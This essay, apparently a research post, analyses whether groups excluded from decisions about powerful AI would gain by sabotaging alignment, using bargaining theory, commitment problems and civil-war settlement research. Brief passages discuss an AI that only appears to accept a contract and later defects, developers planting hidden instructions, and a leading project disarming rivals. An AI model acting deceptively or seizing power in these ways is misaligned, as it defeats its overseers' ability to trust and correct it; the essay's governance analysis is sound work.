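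One example is a chatbot that can produce copyrighted short stories. If a developer asked users whether they would enjoy this, most might say yes, and a reward model trained on their answers would learn to favor it. A negotiated rule could instead let copyright holders refuse. For harmful language, a developer might give more weight to the views of the people it would hurt, because a majority may not notice the harm. In both cases, a minority gets a strong say over what affects it most.

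Part of their argument is that an AI that impartially served all of humanity would conflict with the interests of every developer able to build it, and that concentrating so much power might produce a tyranny of the creators' values. A rule that benefits each side requires less goodwill. People may also find it easier to agree on a few limits than on a ranking of every possible future.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that when people can't agree, each group could often run its own AI, and that this would do little damage where the AI barely affects outsiders. But an excluded group may dispute what counts as affecting outsiders. A farmer may think his AI-run pig farm affects nobody else, while an animal welfarist thinks it affects thousands of pigs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest following rules that people would hypothetically accept, which avoids negotiation but gives a dissenter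 no actual agreement to accept or reject. Their proposal is also for a world with many AI systems. If one project gained overwhelming power, the others might be unable to make it negotiate.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for an AI to work out such agreements without consulting everyone each time. The AI would approximate the Nash solution, which the paper treats as the ideal. In ordinary cases it would follow a familiar rule, which takes little computation. In unusual or important cases it would simulate a negotiation between the people affected. It would choose the method with the highest expected product of everyone's gains, minus a penalty for the resources the method uses.

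They tested the idea on four AI models with 120 easy and 120 hard cases. In one kind of case, an AI agent needs a protected file belonging to a research collaborator it can't reach, and must decide whether to open it without permission. In the hard cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule normally protects. In the easy ones, only the rule-breaker would gain much.

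Models told to follow rules did well on easy cases but poorly on hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the longest answers. Models told to choose a method first fell in between on both accuracy and length, and this approach most clearly helped the smallest model, o4-mini. The researchers wrote the cases and decided the correct answers themselves, so the scores measure how well the models followed the researchers' theory.

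None of this tests a serious conflict of values, because in the hard cases everyone gains. Levine and colleagues also describe a town that bans noise after 10 p.m., but where all the neighbours have agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve. An AI that knew this could sensibly allow an exception. If one neighbour hadn't agreed, an AI that guessed that he had might take away the protection the rule gave him. Minorities often rely on fixed rules because other people are bad at guessing what they would accept.

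### Does a say make losing more acceptable?

A better chatbot alone would do little to remove a reason for sabotage. Suppose a group values other people's AI at 0.2 and needs 0.4 before it would support alignment. An assistant that respects the group's religion might add 0.01, because most of what the group fears is much further in the future.

Fair treatment today could matter more as evidence about that future. Suppose a later, far more powerful AI would be worth 0.7 to the group if it respected the group's values and 0.15 if it didn't. If the group thinks there is a 10% chance that it will, the AI's expected value to the group is about 0.2. If years of fair treatment raised that chance to 50%, the expected value would rise to 0.425, enough for the group to support alignment. Bad treatment could have the opposite effect on a group that had been willing to cooperate.

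The developers' exercises don't show whether people respond this way. OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to participants. Anthropic tested what users thought of the finished models, but its published results don't show whether the people whose statements it dropped accepted the outcome. High average satisfaction would not show this either, because the people most likely to resist may be a small part of the sample.

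A developer could test whether being consulted makes dissenters more willing to accept a rule they oppose. It could randomly invite some members of a dissenting group, but not others, to help write the rule. After the rule went against them, the developer could ask both sets of members whether they thought the process was fair, whether they would use the AI, and whether they would help the project or campaign against it. The invited members might accept the result more readily because somebody had listened to them, or they might be angrier because the developer had asked for their views and then overruled them.

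Even a good result might not hold for more powerful AI. Someone who accepts losing an argument about a chatbot can switch to another chatbot or argue again next year. She may be much less willing to accept a loss that is permanent. A company also has commercial reasons to treat her well while it needs customers, so its behaviour now is weak evidence of how it would treat her if a powerful AI meant it no longer needed them.

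## Why would an excluded group believe the promise will be kept?

An excluded group has to decide whether to leave an AI project alone before it can see whether the developer will keep its promises. By the time those promises come due, the developer may no longer need the group's cooperation.

Suppose a developer promises a group 30% of all future resources. The group thinks there is a 30% chance that the developer will keep its word, and expects nothing otherwise. If the group values resources linearly, the promise is worth 0.3 × 30% = 9% of all future resources to it. If the group could expect 15% by acting now, perhaps by stealing the model and delaying the developer, it would do better to act, even though a promise it could rely on would be worth twice as much as acting.

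The group would need to be at least 50% sure of the promise to accept it. Offering more may not help much, because the developer gains more by breaking a bigger promise. A 50% share with the same 30% chance of payment would be worth exactly 15%. If the larger offer lowered the group's estimate of that chance to 20%, the share would be worth 10%.

This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able to gain by breaking it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that it can cause a war between states that understand each other's motives perfectly. A declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack. Before the First World War, Russia's army was growing, and Germany and Austria feared what Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might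 have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise, so it wasn't worth proposing. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, though it probably didn't cause the war by itself.

People often keep promises because they expect to deal with each other again. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings doesn't protect either of them, because a dead man can't punish the one who betrayed him. Similarly, a group that had lost all its power to a superintelligent AI couldn't punish anyone for breaking a promise to it.

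### How far does power have to shift?

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a condition under which such deals fail. Two sides can share what they save by not fighting, but the deal breaks down if power is about to shift by more than that saving.

Suppose a group has a 40% chance of winning control of AI today, and a fight would destroy a fifth of everything. Fighting now is worth 0.4 × 80% = 32% to it. Next year its chance will be only 5%, so a fight would be worth 4%. The best it could then hope for from a deal is that 4% plus the entire 20% that peace would save, or 24%. It therefore does better to fight now. If its chance were going to fall only to 15%, the best later deal would be worth 12% + 20% = 32%, just enough to keep the peace. (These figures assume that both sides care mostly about the long run.)

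Superintelligence could make the problem worse, because the leader might be able to enforce new terms with almost no effort or losses. Forethought imagines that the first project to build superintelligence might disarm every other military power without bloodshed. The leader would then gain almost nothing by avoiding conflict, and the excluded group could rely only on the leader's goodwill.

Slower change makes fighting less likely but doesn't necessarily protect the weaker side. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which states bargain over land that provides military strength. If each concession shifts power only a little, the states never fight, but at every step the stronger one demands as much as the weaker one will accept. If Mazarr is right that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, an excluded group might lose a great deal without ever having a good moment to resist.

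Negotiating can also weaken a group that relies on surprise, because it gives the other side a chance to act first. In Powell's model, no peaceful division will hold if a fight would destroy a fifth of everything and striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, argues that commitment problems like these create a significant risk of war before any state builds superintelligence.

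### Promises that nobody can enforce

A developer might keep its promise out of conscience or concern for its reputation, but the recent record of AI companies gives an excluded group some reason for doubt. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new rules it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

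Anthropic made the change openly, and there is a case for it, since a company that pauses alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead. But the change released Anthropic from its pledge in the situation where keeping it would hurt the company most. A developer could sincerely promise a share of the future and later find equally good reasons to revise the promise.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that it is voluntary and has no legal force. If a company breaks the accord, the others can complain but can't take that company to court. It is too early to know whether the companies will honour it.

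Neither promise was made to an excluded group, and two cases can't show how likely a developer is to break its word. Still, keeping either promise would require a company to give up far less than 30% of the future, so a developer would be much more tempted to break that larger promise.

### What has kept the peace after civil wars?

The closest empirical evidence comes from civil wars. Rebels who make peace usually have to give up their weapons before they know whether the government will keep the deal. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, studied 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. Only 20% ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55% of wars between states, which can keep their armies after making peace.

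Walter argues that the sides in a war often agree on terms but can't trust each other while they disarm. She therefore looked at whether a foreign power had promised to protect them during that period. Some powers only made a public promise, while others sent more than 10,000 troops. She counted a settlement as successful if it ended the war for at least five years.

| Civil wars | Number | Successful settlements |
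|---|---|---|
| Negotiations with an outside guarantee | 6 | 6 |
| Negotiations without one | 11 | 2 |
| No serious negotiations | 24 | 0 |

The two successes without a guarantee were in Colombia and Yemen, where neither side had an organised army to disband. The contrast with guaranteed settlements is striking, but there were only six of those. Foreign powers may also choose to guarantee the deals that look most likely to last. Comparing only wars in which the sides negotiated reduces this problem but does not remove it.

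In Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, the rebel leader Robert Mugabe said he would rather control the army and let the white leader Ian Smith have every seat in parliament than win a majority of seats while Smith kept the army. His side signed a peace agreement in 1979 only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops and keep them in place until a new government took over. An excluded group might likewise see little value in seats on an AI project's board if someone else controlled the AI.

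A guarantee also has to last long enough. In Laos and Vietnam, fighting resumed soon after outside forces withdrew. In her later book *Committing to Peace*, Walter argues that the sides need protection while they disarm and a guaranteed share of power in the first postwar government.

Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, examined power-sharing in 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They used a statistical method called survival analysis to estimate how long peace lasts, and distinguished agreements to share or divide political, territorial, military and economic power. In their book *Crafting Peace*, they report that the strongest settlements covered all four. Fontana (2020) repeated their analysis with new data and found that commissions, which earlier research had overlooked, were also important in the long term.

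Hoddie and Hartzell (2003), in *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, studied 16 civil war settlements from 1980 to 1996 and found that peace had better prospects when the sides fully carried out the military terms. But sides that already trusted each other may have found those terms easier to carry out, so the terms may not fully explain the better prospects.

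Other researchers doubt that power-sharing works. Pospieszna and Schneider (2013), in *The Illusion of "Peace through Power-sharing"*, found that power-sharing rules did not prevent conflicts from recurring. Cunningham (2006), in *Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, used monthly data on the parties to civil wars since the Second World War and found that wars last longer when more parties can block a settlement. The case for giving every group a share of control is therefore weaker than the case for an outsider who can protect them all.

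### Which groups would a concession satisfy?

A guarantee helps a group that wants a deal but fears betrayal. Stedman (2000), in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, objects that some parties break agreements because they want more power, not because they are afraid. He calls them *spoilers*, a term for parties that believe an agreement harms them and are able to wreck it. He divides them into three types that respond differently to concessions.

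| Type of spoiler | What it wants | Response to concessions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Specific things, such as safety or a share of power | Can accept peace if it gets them | RENAMO in Mozambique |
| Greedy | As much as it can get at an acceptable cost and risk | May demand more unless others set firm limits | UNITA in Angola |
| Total | Complete power | Uses them to grow stronger | The Khmer Rouge in Cambodia |

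In Mozambique, the United Nations met some costly demands from RENAMO, which eventually disarmed and accepted defeat in an election. In Angola, foreign mediators also relied on concessions, but UNITA went back to war after losing an election in 1992, and about 300,000 people died. The Khmer Rouge signed a peace agreement and then refused to disarm. The United Nations held Cambodia's election without them, which Stedman thinks weakened them.

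Stedman calls his findings provisional. He examined only five cases and judged for himself which type each spoiler was. Negotiators have a harder task, because they must identify the type before they know the outcome. A party that stalls may be afraid, may want a better deal, or may be waiting for a chance to take everything, and it has an obvious reason to say it is afraid.

A religious community that only wants AI to leave its schools alone is like a limited spoiler. A state that raised its demands whenever others gave way would be a greedy spoiler. The fanatics who want everyone else in hell would be total spoilers, and giving them resources to try to win their trust could be disastrous.

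Concessions can also create new opponents. *Peace for Our Time* argues that power-sharing after civil wars reduces violence only among those who sign the agreement. Armed groups left out may keep fighting, and quarrels over how to divide the gains can split a rebel movement and lead to new rebellions. GSDRC's *Peace building and spoilers* summarises an article arguing that peace processes imposed from outside or badly designed can encourage spoilers. A church that accepted a share of AI's benefits might similarly lose its most determined members to a breakaway group that thought the share was too small or the deal a betrayal.

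Leaving dangerous groups out can be worse than including them if nobody protects the agreement from them. Rwanda's 1993 peace agreement gave the mostly Tutsi rebels half of the army's officer posts but no role to the CDR, a party of Hutu extremists. The rebels had insisted on excluding the CDR and hoped that strong peacekeepers would contain it. The United Nations sent a weaker force than the agreement called for, and Hutu extremists launched a genocide that killed more than 800,000 people. Stedman doesn't think inclusion would have satisfied the CDR. He faults the agreement for having no plan to deal with the group.

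### No balance of power afterwards

Britain could protect both sides in Zimbabwe because it was stronger than either of them. If one project built superintelligence far ahead of everyone else, there might be nobody strong enough to protect other groups from it. The guarantors Walter studied also needed to stay only until the former enemies had built a government and army in which each had some power. After superintelligence, such a balance might never develop, and the guarantee would have to last as long as the promise. Walter counted five years of peace as a success, but five years would be too short for a group that had given up its chance to influence the whole future.

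This difference may be smaller than it looks. Forethought says the leading project's advantage would depend on how fast and for how long AI improved, and how much the project relied on others. If its rivals stayed close behind, or it needed chips that only they could make, they could still punish it for breaking a promise. An excluded group can't know in advance whether they will have that power, so it would be safer to set up protections while other parties are still strong enough to insist on them.

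### Ways to bind an AI project

**Inspection of the alignment target.** Outside experts could read the AI's written constitution, watch its training, and test whether it would honour the clause that gave a group its 30%. This would help against a developer that planned to cheat from the start. But Forethought expects that, by default, the project's governing board would have the final say over unclear parts of the constitution and could also change it. The board could therefore pass the inspection and delete the clause a year later. A few executives might also train a second AI in secret. Inspectors would need continuous access, and someone would need the power to stop the project if they found a problem. Once the project had gained overwhelming power, inspectors could still discover a broken promise but would be unable to do anything about it.

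Suppose three governments control an AI jointly by each holding part of a digital key, and nobody can run or retrain the AI without all three parts. No single government could then use the AI to rewrite the deal. But the government with the computers on its territory might seize them, or copy the model's weights before the key protected them. This would be most tempting shortly before the AI became powerful enough to settle the contest. Each government could also refuse to supply its part unless the others gave it more. Requiring only two parts would prevent that, but it would let any two governments cut out the third. A small community with no part of the key would still depend on the governments' goodwill.

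A developer can make a promise more believable by issuing some of the equity early. Suppose the group in the example, which was promised 30%, immediately received 9 percentage points that nobody could take back. The other 21 points, with a 30% chance of being delivered, would be worth 6.3 points. The total would be 15.3%, slightly more than the 15% the group could get by acting now.

Shares in AI companies, as in Bostrom's open global investment model, provide only some of this security. An investor can sell them before the developer becomes too powerful, but then she no longer has a financial reason to want alignment to succeed. If she keeps them, the host government could later seize the company, tax away its profits or freeze foreigners' accounts, and it would have most to gain when the shares were most valuable. A group paid in advance could also take the money and sabotage the project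 anyway.

Some concessions would also make a rival more dangerous. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid a war by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, and a developer could similarly share chips or models. But in 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more. A developer might refuse to give a rival advanced chips for the same reason.

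Forethought favours a project run by several democratic governments, because the others could resist if one became authoritarian. The project would fix each country's voting power in advance, so that none could take over by rapidly increasing its number of citizens, including digital ones.

Fixed votes wouldn't stop members from combining against each other. Suppose the leading country has 52% of the votes and changing the AI's constitution takes two thirds. The leading country would need partners with only another 15%. A member with 10% could lose its protection whenever the others agreed to remove it. Countries outside the project would have no votes, and Forethought recommends giving them assurances but doesn't explain what would make those assurances credible.

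Forethought also wants the first arrangement to be temporary. Members would renegotiate it after a fixed number of years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did, and could use advanced AI to help design something better. That is sensible if the main danger is a badly designed government. But the renegotiation might come just after a weaker member had lost its bargaining power. Keeping the old terms in force until every member accepted new ones would be safer for the weaker member, but it would also let any member block an improvement.

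Developers could try to build an AI that would enforce a deal with an excluded group even if they ordered it to stop. A foreign guarantor in a civil war may lose interest or leave, but developers have some influence over an AI's goals. If they succeeded, the AI could protect the group after every human guarantor had become too weak to do so.

The developers could still cheat before the AI began enforcing the contract, by training it to obey a hidden instruction or by giving themselves the right to reinterpret the terms. The AI could also defect later if it had only appeared to accept the contract and nobody could stop it any more. The group would therefore need alignment to succeed, which gives it a reason not to damage the training. A contract that nobody could change would also preserve mistakes, such as a clause that unexpectedly harmed the group's own children.

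An AI guarantor wouldn't have to be perfect to change the group's decision. If inspection raised the group's confidence from 30% to 60% that it would receive the promised 30% share, the promise's expected value would rise from 9% to 18%. The group would then do better to accept than to take the 15% it could get by acting now.

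## Can one agreement satisfy every group at once?

A developer who could satisfy any one group may be unable to satisfy all of them, because every share comes out of the same resources. If the amount is fixed, every group can get its reservation share only if those shares add up to no more than 1. If four groups need 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the total is 1.1, so at least one group will still have a reason for sabotage however the developer divides the resources.

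Trade can close the gap if two groups can use the same resources. Suppose the first group wants wild forests and the second wants places for religious retreats. If a tenth of all resources can serve both purposes, the two groups together need 0.6 instead of 0.7, and all four need exactly 1. That leaves no margin, so the deal would fail again if one of the smaller groups turned out to need 0.21.

### Why the shares can add up to too much

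If the four groups all fought each other for control, their true chances of winning couldn't add up to more than 1. But each group may be considering what it could get by attacking while the others don't, and those amounts can add up to more than the total available.

Ray (2010) shows in *Multiple Threats to Peace* how this can happen even if everyone has the same information and keeps every promise. In his model, any group can fight the rest of society for all the resources. A small group fights hard for its size because each member would get a large share if it won. In one version, a group with 10% of the population would win a quarter of the time. After subtracting the effort it puts into fighting, it could expect the equivalent of about 16% of all the resources.

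Society could afford to give one such group 16%, because the fight would waste nearly 19% of the total. But seven groups of that size would need 109% between them, even if the remaining 30% of the population got nothing. (Ray says that six groups are enough, but by his formula six would need only 94%.)

The threats can also come from groups with overlapping membership. A settlement between rich and poor may do nothing for a religious minority with members in both classes. An AI agreement among states could similarly leave out a religious movement with followers in all of them. Ray suggests that settling one division might even encourage people to organise around another, though he leaves this for future work.

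Dividing resources doesn't help two faiths that each insist on sole control of the same hill, because each has a reservation share of the whole hill, and those shares add up to 2 when only 1 is available. It also would not settle a dispute between a group that wants to ban factory farming everywhere and one that insists on keeping its factory farms.

Money might settle such disputes if the losers would accept compensation. In Ray's model, conflicts over a good that a whole group enjoys together can be easier to prevent than conflicts over money, because winning no longer gives a small group more per member. But he doubts that any reasonable payment would persuade Muslims to accept India becoming a Hindu state, or Hindus to accept the reverse.

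### Could any AI make everyone better off?

Cederborg claims in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that anything a powerful AI does will make someone worse off. This applies to large groups, where a few people can rule out every option. Suppose one person in a billion would rather have no superintelligence than one that leaves heretics unpunished. A committee of 100 will almost certainly not include such a person, but the world has about eight of them. If even one of the people they call heretics objects to being punished, no AI can suit everyone.

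The objectors don't have to be cruel. One believer may think that any AI able to give the disputed hill to his faith has a duty to do so, and a believer from the other faith may think the same about hers. If both would rather have no superintelligence than one that neglects this duty, no AI is acceptable to both. Some of these believers might change their minds if they knew more, and Cederborg's claim is a conjecture about how much people's values vary, but it is quite plausible in a population of eight billion.

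Whether one agreement can satisfy every group depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose a man values a world without superintelligence at 0.5 and an AI that tolerates heretics at 0.3. If the baseline is a world without superintelligence, the AI makes him worse off. But suppose somebody will build such an AI anyway, with a 40% chance of killing everyone, which he values at 0. The present course is then worth 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 to him. A deal that cut the risk to 10% would be worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so he would gain from it even though he still dislikes the AI.

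No such change of baseline would win over a man who values the tolerant AI at −0.1, because he would rather everyone died than have that AI succeed. Making the AI more likely to succeed lowers the value he expects from the future from −0.06 to −0.09.

The claim also depends on counting every kind of preference. If the AI considered only what people want for themselves, curing a disease could easily benefit some people and harm nobody, but animal welfarists would lose most of their influence. Under the narrower rule in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, the AI would disregard a wish to punish someone unless that person approved of the AI considering it. That rule wouldn't resolve the dispute over the hill, because neither believer's demand is about a person.

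A deal can prevent sabotage without making everyone better off, because even people who bitterly oppose it may have no reason to sabotage alignment. Suppose the man who would rather everyone died could lower alignment's chance of success by only one in 100,000, and trying would make him worse off by 0.01 of the difference, by his values, between an empty world and his ideal one. He would gain from sabotage only if he thought the AI was worse than failure by more than 1,000 times that difference.

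### When groups exaggerate what they need

Adding up reservation shares also requires knowing them. Each group knows its own share much better than the developer does and has an obvious reason to overstate it.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this problem can prevent worthwhile deals even between two parties. They consider a seller with one object and a buyer who may want it, and assume that:

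- Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only the probabilities of the other's possible values.
- The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a range that overlaps with the other's.
- Both care only about their average gain, so neither minds risk.
- Either can refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining rule can ensure that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.

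We can treat an excluded group as selling its cooperation to the developer. Suppose the least the group would accept and the most the developer would pay could each be anything from 0 to 1, with every amount equally likely. Both name a price at the same time. If the developer's offer is at least as high as the group's demand, they split the difference. When both bargain as well as they can, a group that would accept 0.3 demands 0.45, and a developer that would pay 0.5 offers about 0.42. The deal fails, although any payment between 0.3 and 0.5 would have made both better off.

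To complete every worthwhile deal here while keeping both sides honest and willing to take part, a rule would have to give each side, on average, the entire gain from the deal. That adds up to twice the gain available, so an outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6 on average.

The losses can still be modest. Under the split-the-difference rule, the two agree only when the developer's value exceeds the group's by at least 0.25. This prevents 44% of the worthwhile deals but keeps 84% of the possible gain, because the deals that fail are the least valuable. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other voluntary rule does better on average without a subsidy.

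A developer could also make one fixed offer. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, found that a fixed price can achieve at least half of the possible gains despite private information, if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, report that two parties can trade efficiently if they dislike risk strongly enough. Satiable groups may therefore be easier to deal with, since they have less to gain from gambling on a higher demand.

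Agreement becomes much harder to reach when more parties must consent. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision about a change that needs everyone's consent. When each person's valuation of the change is private and independent of the others', the chance that everyone approves it, even if it is worthwhile, falls towards zero as the number of people grows.

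Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, reach a similar result when people know something about their neighbours' values, if the rules treat everyone alike. In a large group, either almost nothing changes or the group forces a change on someone. Suppose the group taxes those who gain from a change and compensates those who lose. The winners will understate their gains and the losers will exaggerate their losses. A lie can backfire by making the whole change fail, but one person's answer hardly affects the decision when the group is large.

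American oil fields illustrate the problem. When several companies drill into the same field, they generally do better if one operator runs it for all of them. Almost everyone agreed that this was more efficient, but Lehrer and Neeman cite research reporting that as late as 1975, more than a century after oil was discovered in America, as many as 60% of Oklahoma's fields and 80% of Texas's were not fully run this way. An agreement about AI that gave each of eight billion people a veto would probably do worse.

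Each group may also know better than the others how much damage it could do. Bester and Wärneryd (2006), in *Conflict and the Social Contract*, found that when two sides are unsure of each other's strength and fighting would destroy little, no contract can rule out conflict. That is worrying if a superintelligent AI could defeat its rivals with hardly any destruction.

### The last group to sign

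Even when groups hide nothing from each other, one can gain by waiting to sign. Suppose ten groups would share a gain of 100 from an agreement that needs all their signatures. Nine sign in return for 5 each, which leaves 55. The tenth can demand nearly all of the 55, because the others get nothing unless it signs. Every group can predict this, so each would rather sign last, and perhaps nobody signs.

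One remedy is to let the agreement take effect once eight of the ten groups have signed, and to give shares only to those that sign. The tenth group can then demand no more than its cooperation is worth. This works less well if a single group could wreck the whole project, since it would have that power whether or not the rules required its signature.

Having all groups sign at the same time would also help, as would a promise that later signers won't get better terms. But a group with unusually strong objections may need better terms, and the others can't easily tell it from a group that is just holding out for them.

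### Agreements that leave someone out

Some groups may prefer a smaller agreement to one that includes everyone. Suppose groups A, B and C can produce a value of 1 together, any two can produce 0.8, and one alone can produce nothing. An equal division gives each a third. A and B could do better by leaving C out and taking 0.4 each. C could then offer B 0.5 and keep 0.3. That would leave A with nothing, so A would have a reason to offer C more than 0.3.

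The *core* is the set of divisions that no group or alliance could improve on by making its own agreement. In this example it is empty, because each of the three pairs will break away unless it gets at least 0.8. Those three requirements add up to 2.4 but count every group twice, so the groups need 1.2 in total and have only 1 to divide. Ray's proof uses a more general version of this calculation.

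If two groups could produce only 0.6 without the third, the same count would give 0.9, and an equal division would hold. If C could respond to exclusion with sabotage that cut what A and B produced from 0.8 to 0.6, they would have no reason to leave it out. A harmless group would lack this protection, so it has the most to gain from a rule against removing any member without that member's consent.

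### Is it cheaper to share or to defend?

If universal agreement is impossible, developers and their allies can give shares only to groups able to do harm, include most groups and guard against the rest, or rely entirely on security and deterrence. To choose, they need to compare what they would give up by granting a group a share with the resources they would need to guard against that group.

Suppose alignment has a chance *p* of succeeding without sabotage. To those already in the agreement, success with all resources is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and resources have linear value. If they give the group a share *s* and it cooperates, they expect *p*(1 − *s*). If they guard against it instead, they pay *k* for security, and sabotage still lowers the chance of success by *r*, so they expect *p* − *r* − *k*. Including the group is better for them when *s* is less than

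(*r* + *k*)/*p*

The table applies this to three invented groups, with *p* at 70%.

| Group | Share it needs | Cost of security (*k*) | Remaining loss in chance of success (*r*) | Most worth paying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small religious community | 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.9% | Include |
| Rival state | 15% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 21% | Include |
| Movement with large demands | 30% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 4% | Guard |

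Treating each group separately makes inclusion look better than it is, because the same locks and inspections protect against many groups at once. If twenty groups each need 1% of resources, including them all would take 20%. But if security against all twenty cost 0.05 and left a 0.02 loss in the chance of success, it would be worth giving them at most 10% in total.

Better security can also reduce the share needed to keep a group from gaining by sabotage. The earlier group, which could lower the chance of success by ten percentage points, needed a 25% share. If better security halved the damage it could do, it would need only 12.5%. Relying on security alone would avoid giving the group even that 12.5%, but the group would keep looking for a weakness.

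On these calculations, a peaceful faith with 80 million followers might get nothing while a militia of 10,000 got 1%. That is hard to defend, since the faith's members have to live with the AI too and have done nothing to deserve less. Rewarding only dangerous groups also gives other groups a reason to become dangerous. In *A Model of Ethnic Conflict* (Esteban and Ray, 2007), people mobilise, often violently, because they believe the government may give in.

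A fairer agreement would guarantee everyone a basic share, whether or not they could do harm. If a fifth of all resources were divided equally among everyone, the faith would get 0.2%. The most easily satisfied group in the earlier examples needed only a third of that to reach a value of 0.4, so the basic share might remove many groups' reasons for sabotage without any negotiation over threats. A rival state would probably need more, and giving it extra would still reward its power. The others could reduce that reward by offering the state protections that every country would get, such as a ban on using AI to attack any of them.
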